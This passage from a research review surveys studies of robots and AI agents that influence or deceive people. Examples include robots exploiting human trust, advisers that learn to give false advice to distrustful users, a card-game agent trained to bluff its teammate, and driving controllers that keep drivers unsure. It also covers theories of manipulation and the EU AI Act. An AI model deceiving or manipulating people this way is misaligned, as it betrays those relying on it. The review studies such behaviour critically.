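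Deception also becomes less useful once people know about it. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, studied displays on the outside of self-driving cars that show other drivers whether the car intends to go first or yield. They calculated that a false signal could have made 40 of 484 recorded encounters at a junction safer. For example, a car that means to go first might signal that it will yield. A driver who was already going to wait may then expect the car to slow down, and so brake harder and leave a larger gap.

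In a driving simulator, 24 people turned left across the path of such a car. Half received no warning that the display might be false. For them, the average gap between the vehicles was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 with an honest one and 3.40 with one that sometimes deceived them. Most of the improvement therefore came with honest signals. The warned half rated their trust in the honest display at 5.2 out of 10, compared with 8.3 in the unwarned half, and the two vehicles took longer to get through the junction than with no display. The warned drivers were at least as safe, perhaps because they were more careful. With 12 people in each group, these figures are rough, but they suggest that a policy of occasional helpful lies would also make people doubt the honest signals.

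### Misleading people about the robot's goal

Chen and colleagues' robot shared the team's reward, so it had no reason to lower the person's trust except to prevent breakages. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, considered robots whose goals differ from the person's. They use "trust" to mean the person's assumption that the robot acts only to do its task, not to influence the person watching.

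In their example, a robot and a person set a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry plates in the same turn. Every plate on the table is worth 1 point to each of them. For carrying n plates in a turn, the robot loses 0.2n² points and the person loses 0.25n². The person does not know how many points the robot loses for carrying plates.

A robot that did not try to influence the person would carry two plates each turn. A robot that takes its influence into account can do better by carrying only one plate in the first turn. The second plate of a trip adds 1 point and takes three times as much effort as the first, so an honest robot would leave it behind only if the effort of carrying the first plate were equivalent to more than a third of a point. The person therefore concludes that carrying is hard for the robot, with an average estimate of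 0.67 points for that effort instead of the true 0.2, and carries two plates in the second turn.

| | Plates carried by robot | Plates carried by person | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts openly | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot exploits trust | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table is a plate short.

Suspicion protects a person only if they already know something about the robot. Losey and Sadigh also calculated what would happen with a fully rational person who knows that the robot may be trying to mislead them. If this person starts with no idea how hard it is for the robot to carry plates, they still carry two, because a robot that really had difficulty would behave the same way. If they have good reason to think that carrying plates is easy for the robot, the trick fails and the robot carries all four. A trusting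 person carries two plates in both cases.

Misleading behaviour sometimes helped the person. In a simulation where a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, the robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person to take over. Both did better than with robots that never did this. But when the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the misleading robot could do worse than the others.

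Losey and Sadigh then had ten people use a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. The robot was supposed to keep the pendulum upright and get the person involved, which could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients may let a machine do too much. The robot always helped in five trials, and in five others it began by pushing the pendulum off balance.

When the robot did this, people did significantly more of the work, and the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although this was still one of its goals. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot hardly changed, going from 5.45 to 5.05. Like the people given explanations of game-playing agents, they misread the system but felt that they understood it.

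The experiment is weaker evidence that the false belief made people work harder, because a pendulum that has been pushed over needs more correction whatever the person thinks of the robot's motives. The researchers also programmed the push as a fixed rule inspired by their model, so the robot did not work out for itself that misleading people would be useful.

### Advice that the robot expects people to reject

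A robot's plans also depend on what it assumes people do when they don't trust it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each of 15 sites. Trust follows the Beta model from Guo and Yang's earlier work, and the person accepts the advice with a probability equal to their trust. If they don't accept it, they either ignore the robot and decide for themselves (the "disuse" model) or do the opposite of what it recommends (the "reverse psychology" model).

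With reverse psychology, a person who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it advises, so the robot can make use of distrust. If trust is 0.2 and the robot thinks the gear is necessary, recommending the gear gets the person to use it 20% of the time, while advising against it does so 80% of the time. A trust of 0.5 is worst for the robot because neither kind of advice works more than half the time. The robot therefore benefits from moving trust away from 0.5 in either direction, and lowering it is quicker. In the simulation, a failure counted twice as much as a success, so from α = 100 and β = 100, one success would raise trust to 0.52 and one failure would lower it to 0.45. The best policy near 0.5 was therefore to give bad advice.

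Guo and colleagues' remedy is to add a bonus to the reward whenever the robot's advice raises trust:

reward at site k = mission reward + λ(k) if trust rises

The weight λ(k) is about 30 points at the first site and shrinks to 0.04 at the last, compared with a 110-point penalty for meeting a threat without protective gear. The following averages are from simulations with an accurate robot and a person who actually used reverse psychology.

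| Starting trust | Reward | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Mission only | −798 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | With trust bonus | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | With trust bonus | −833 | 0.35 |

When trust started high, the bonus barely hurt the mission's results. When trust started low, the bonus stopped it from declining but made the results noticeably worse. The bonus also stopped working at the last site, where it was close to zero and the robot had no later sites to plan for, so the robot went back to misleading anyone who distrusted it.

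The manipulation disappeared when the robot assumed disuse, because it gains nothing by giving bad advice to someone who ignores it. The study had no human participants, and the research Guo and colleagues cite on reverse psychology is about how people treat each other, not how they treat robots. In later work on the same kind of mission, Bhat and colleagues assumed that people who reject advice usually choose what looks best to them. When trust started low and the person ignored the robot's advice, a robot that wrongly expected reverse psychology scored −809, worse than the −711 scored by a robot that expected to be ignored.

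An agent can learn the same strategy from data. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) used offline RL to train a robot on 8,000 simulated games of Cheat, a card game in which players bluff about the cards they put down. The robot could tell when the opponent was cheating and advised a simulated teammate whether to challenge. When the robot was rewarded only for the team's success, it learned to give false advice if its teammate distrusted it.

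Yu and colleagues then added a reward for trust that applied only when trust was low. Successful uses of reverse psychology fell from 3,484 to 192 when the opponent was cheating, but rose from 454 to 1,468 when the opponent was honest. In the first case, false advice leads the teammate to challenge, and the cards are turned over, revealing that the robot was wrong. In the second, the teammate does not challenge and the cards stay face down. Yu and colleagues regard this as an intelligent balance between trust and performance, but it also shows a weakness of rewarding trust, because the robot loses reward only for deception that its teammate can discover. The robot's advice also became much less useful to a distrustful teammate, who made the right call 42% of the time instead of 73%.

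### Influence that people get used to

Most of these models describe a person who reacts to the robot in a fixed way, but real people learn. In experiments by Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, 2025), people at first gave way to a drone or a self-driving car that cut across their path, but with experience they found ways to avoid or ignore its influence. The remedy was to make the robot harder to predict. Over 25 crossings, a drone that switched at random between yielding early and yielding late spent less time backing away from the 11 participants than one that always yielded at the same distance. In a driving simulator with 20 people, a car that planned for people's changing expectations kept slowing them down over 30 encounters on each of two kinds of road, but adding random noise to a simpler car's movements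 did not have this lasting effect.

An unpredictable car may be hard to trust, as the work on legible motion would suggest. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller that weighs influence over a person against that person's trust. In the test, a self-driving car has to merge repeatedly into the lane of the same human driver. If the driver expects the car to give way, they speed up and block it.

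BAIT estimates two hidden quantities. One is φ, the driver's slowly changing belief about whether the car will yield, from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will give way). The other is the driver's strategy at that moment, which is how much they care about getting ahead compared with avoiding a crash. The controller keeps 20 guesses about φ and, for each one, 50 guesses about the strategy. It gives more weight to guesses that fit what the driver does. It then simulates 100 possible sequences of its own actions, rules out those that are too risky or too unlikely to complete the merge, and favours the ones with the lowest value of

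β · influence cost + (1 − β) · trust cost

The influence cost is 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ², and the trust cost is 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)². H measures the driver's uncertainty, which is 0 when φ is either 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when φ is 0.5.

| Driver's belief φ | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (expects it to push in) | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 (cannot tell) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 (expects it to yield) | 0.39 | 0.20 |

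With β at 1, the car tries to influence the driver by keeping them unsure what it will do. With β at 0, it tries to be predictable and accommodating. An adaptive version switches β to 1 if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and otherwise returns it to 0.

Thirty people drove against each version of the car 20 times in a simulator. Drivers increasingly took advantage of the predictable car. The adaptive car limited this about as well as the one that always tried to influence drivers. The median ratings on a seven-point scale were as follows.

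| Version | "I trusted this AV to behave safely" | "I felt comfortable" |
|---|---|---|
| Always predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Always seeking influence | 2 | 2 |

Mun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive car limits the loss of trust, and the difference between 3 and 2 was statistically significant. But the adaptive car's rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale, so the typical driver did not trust it. People also found it harder to anticipate than the predictable car. The participants met each car 20 times in one session, which is short compared with months of commuting. A test of ten merges with real vehicles showed that the controller runs fast enough, but the test did not measure trust.

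The planner's measure of trust is predictability with a preference for yielding. It doesn't include whether the driver thinks the car is safe. A driver who gives the car a 50% chance of yielding may be well calibrated, if it yields half the time. But that estimate doesn't help the driver predict what the car will do at the next merge, so their trust has very little of what Lee and See call resolution.

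It is also unclear whether the car has to be unpredictable. A car that reliably pushed in whenever it had the right of way would be easy to predict, and drivers might learn to let it through. Mun and colleagues tried a predictable, assertive car in simulation, and it did no better than the predictable, yielding one. However, they had programmed the simulated driver to become aggressive whenever it stayed confident about what the car would do, even if it expected the car to push in. That assumption may explain why the assertive car did no better, and the 30 people in the simulator never drove against that car.

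## When is an agent's influence on people acceptable?

People use some agents, such as a maths tutor or an app that prompts them to walk, because they want to change. A ban on all influence would rule out these agents, along with almost every other system that people talk to or look at. A workable rule has to separate manipulation from influence that people can accept, but philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is.

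Three hypothetical RL agents show where the main accounts differ. A tutor chooses the order of a pupil's exercises and learns that a few early successes make the pupil more interested in maths. A video feed learns that people who have started a long series keep watching even when they no longer enjoy it. A rehabilitation robot learns to pretend that its arm is too weak to lift a cup, so that the patient lifts the cup for exercise.

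### What makes influence manipulative?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons that a person can weigh, and from coercion, which openly leaves them only one reasonable option. Ways to manipulate people include lying to them, tempting them, making them feel guilty and exploiting mental shortcuts such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

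By this definition the robot manipulates its patient, because the trick works by giving the patient a false belief. The tutor probably does not manipulate the pupil. Early successes are real evidence that the pupil can do maths, and a pupil who asked why the first exercises were easy would understand the answer. The feed is harder to classify. It exploits people's reluctance to abandon something they have already put time into, and viewers may not notice. But perhaps nobody at the company intended the feed to do this, and it is unclear whether a learned policy can intend anything.

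A small change in the definition of manipulation can change whether an agent counts as manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface that reveals a chatbot's manipulative tactics to its user, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. The robot is not manipulative by this definition, because the patient knows it is there to get them to exercise and only its method is hidden.

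In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss four marks of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but do not settle on a single definition. An agent has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective. This does not require a human-like mind. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the agent is trying to change them. Under one definition of harm they discuss, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it.

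| Mark | Tutor | Feed | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if it earns reward for later progress | Yes, if it earns reward for viewing time | Yes, if it earns reward for the patient's exercise |
| Intent | Likely, if it adapts to keep the pupil interested | Likely, if it adapts to keep people watching | Likely, if it pretends only when this gets the patient moving |
| Covertness | Low, because a pupil can understand the method | High, because viewers rarely know why they see a video | High, because the trick fails if the patient knows |
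| Harm | Unlikely | Depends on what viewers would have done otherwise | Better health, but a false belief |

The tutor and the feed both succeed by changing people, so incentive and intent do not distinguish them. Manipulation does not require an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet. Intent still helps exclude accidents, such as a manipulative action an agent takes once while exploring at random.

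That leaves covertness and harm, which are both hard to define. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but does not agree is being coerced. But people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its makers trained it or even that it is running, and it is unclear which of these makes its influence covert. Surveys do not settle the question either, since people can be wrong about what influenced them and tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

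Open influence can also seem manipulative. Someone may recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. Susser and colleagues would call this an attempt at manipulation that failed to stay hidden, which seems strange because the tactic worked. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

### Nudging and autonomy

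The robot's designers might defend its trick as a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any deliberate change to the setting of a choice that is meant to influence what people choose. For example, a cafeteria might put healthy food at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein argue that people are so sensitive to their surroundings that whoever arranges a choice will influence it anyway, and may as well do so for people's benefit. The tutor can't avoid this influence either, because some exercise has to come first.

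This argument shows that some influence is unavoidable, but the robot could avoid its trick by asking the patient to lift the cup. Susser and colleagues judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit people's weaknesses or help to correct them. A nutrition label is open and helps people think, so it is not manipulative. The cafeteria's arrangement is plausibly manipulative, though its benefits might still justify it. A cafeteria shows everyone the same shelf, but a learning agent can nudge far more precisely because it can try different arrangements on each person and keep whatever works.

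Susser and colleagues object that manipulation harms people's autonomy, their capacity to decide for reasons they recognise as their own. This harm remains even if the manipulator helps someone reach a goal they chose themselves. They imagine a person who has struggled with a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. The person would be glad but might also be confused and suspicious. The robot's patient may be pleased with a stronger arm, but they lifted the cup to help a weak robot, not because they had decided to exercise.

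One reply is that other benefits can outweigh the harm to autonomy. Susser and colleagues accept this, for example when manipulation is the only way to save a life, but expect such cases to be rare. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to their article, argues that a person can be fully autonomous even while being manipulated. If so, experiments are needed to find out whether a technology reduces autonomy. This reply is plausible for a single trick that serves the patient's own goal of recovering. It is less convincing if the robot uses tricks every day for months, since the patient may never learn to exercise without them. The patient would also be wrong about what the robot can lift, as people are after a robot fails on purpose.

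### Consent and changes of mind

People can agree to influence in advance, for instance by asking a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. The patient could also agree that the robot may sometimes pretend to be weak. This would make the trick less covert, but it could also reduce the patient's trust in the robot. In the driving simulator experiment with deceptive displays, people who had been warned trusted even the honest signals less.

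Advance consent is harder to interpret when somebody changes their mind. For example, Alice might tell her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for fast food, and then want a burger. Refusing would deny her authority over her own dinner, but if the assistant orders the burger, people can't use it to resist temptation. In their 2024 work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive rule exists for such conflicts, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without one.

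What led Alice to make her new request matters. She may have a craving of the kind she had prepared for, or she may have learned that her health has improved. If the assistant has spent weeks soothing her worries about her health, the request is weak evidence of consent, because the assistant helped produce it.

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues suggested asking people how they want to change, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. For example, a social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its site next month. Requiring approval both times would rule out converting someone to conspiracy theories that he approves of only once he believes them. It would also rule out making someone a poet if he wants that now but will hate it later.

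Whether people accept an influence still depends on when designers ask them. Diana would reject a nudge to exercise while she is tired on the sofa, but might have welcomed it when she signed up for the training app. Companies also have a reason not to ask, or to ignore the answer, if users want to spend less time on their products.

### Limits on how far an agent may change people

Designers could instead limit how much an agent changes people, whatever the direction. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose comparing a person's expected preferences under the agent's policy with their expected preferences under a baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the agent has to satisfy

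Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a limit at each step.

Suppose a feed raises someone's interest in short videos from 4 to 6 on a 10-point scale, and the baseline would have left it at 4. If the change lasts ten weeks, it uses 20 points of the budget. If it disappears after one week, it uses only 2. The budget therefore penalises lasting change more than brief change, which makes sense for a feed but less sense for a tutor, whose purpose is to have a lasting effect.

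Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the gap from the baseline. With δ at 2, the feed may raise the person's interest by 2 points overnight but may never raise it by 3, however slowly. To limit speed, designers would have to limit how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages. If designers averaged over all users, a feed that pushed half of them 3 points to the political left and half 3 points to the right would show no change, so designers would need to check each user separately.

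Whether the agent passes can depend on the baseline. Suppose a pupil's interest in maths would be 4 without a tutor, 7 with a human tutor and 7.5 with the RL tutor. The RL tutor's influence is then 3.5 points compared with no tutor, but 0.5 compared with a human tutor. A limit of 1 point would forbid it under the first baseline and permit it under the second. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. A company might prefer to compare its feed with a rival's that is just as habit-forming, to make its own influence look small. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention can protect existing harms, such as an addiction.

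Under another of Kanwal and Tran's rules, an agent should not, on average, increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This rule separates two cases that are identical in Carroll and colleagues' formal model, because converting Bob gives him false beliefs and getting Diana off the sofa does not. It could also count against the robot that pretends to be weak. But it would not stop the feed, which can keep people watching without telling them anything false. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a factual error. Kanwal and Tran present no experiments and leave designers to choose the limits, the baseline and how to measure preferences.

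### Letting users steer

Users can also try to influence the agent. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes a music listener who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. In Shirali's model, the listener decides rationally whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue. The platform is designed to keep them listening for as long as possible.

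Suppose the singer's music keeps the listener going for 30 songs on average and calm music for 10. If the listener always accepts calm music, the platform does better by offering the singer unless

chance of accepting the singer × 30 < 10

The listener therefore has to refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time, giving up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Users with a shorter horizon end up serving the platform's goal. The necessary horizon can be long, and it also depends on other users, because people who really do want the singer affect what the platform offers by default.

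The necessary horizon can be considerably shorter if users can make a small extra effort, such as an additional click, to tell the platform that they do not want something without having to stop listening. This result is theoretical, and the model assumes that the platform responds optimally and that users' interests stay fixed during a session. If a feed had already changed what people wanted, the extra click would help them steer it towards their new preferences.

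Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets of manipulation is not enough to neutralise it, because they also need to know who is manipulating them, which tactics the manipulator is using and why.

### Should agents learn each person's preferences?

An agent that learned each user's preferences could take over some of this work. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. For example, a beginner and an expert need different explanations of the same idea. Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15–30% better than others on LaMP, which tests personalised writing and related tasks.

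The same knowledge would help a manipulator, because a model that knows someone's values and fears can choose the argument or emotional appeal most likely to work on them. It could also gradually shift their preferences towards whatever benefits its maker, or satisfy their current tastes so well that they never reconsider them. Gârbacea replies that pooled training influences people too, by making them more alike. In one study Gârbacea cites, the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of language models. These are good reasons to worry about both approaches, but Gârbacea goes too far in calling pooled training manipulation, because a uniform style does not target anyone's particular weaknesses.

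Gârbacea's solution is "bounded personalization". Models could freely adapt their style, tone and level of detail, but would need safeguards, such as user control, before adapting to someone's views on sensitive subjects. They would also have to apply the same standards of factual accuracy and safety to everyone. However, flattery is partly a matter of tone, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship. A model that learned a user likes praise could influence that user's judgment while staying within Gârbacea's limits.

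### The European Union's ban

The EU has made some manipulation by AI illegal. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) summarise the conditions. The main ban covers an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
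- Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same conditions about behaviour and harm but applies even if the system doesn't use a manipulative technique.

The tutor would almost certainly be legal. The robot deceives its patient and changes the patient's behaviour, but it would probably fall outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The law is therefore narrower than Susser and colleagues' account, which holds that even well-meant manipulation does some harm.

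The feed is the least certain case. A regulator would not have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's choices, because an effect on behaviour is enough. But the technique still has to be purposefully manipulative, and it is unclear how this applies to a method that an agent discovered on its own. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes identifying such techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. It defines intent as a systematic pattern, not a human state of mind. The regulator would also have to show that hours of unwanted viewing amount to significant harm. If the feed specifically exploited children's weaknesses, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might be easier to apply.

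The Commission's guidelines are not binding. They call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million, or more for very large companies.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act but left the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, written before August, reported no formal enforcement action over prohibited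 practices.

Proving a violation could be difficult. Carroll and colleagues note that outside researchers can rarely examine large recommender systems, and that companies have little reason to publish evidence of manipulation. They also cite Willis, who argues in work on consumer law that courts cannot easily ask how a reasonable person would react to a message aimed at one individual at one moment. A company that personalises everything may produce so many versions that it cannot monitor them all, or recover the one a particular user saw.
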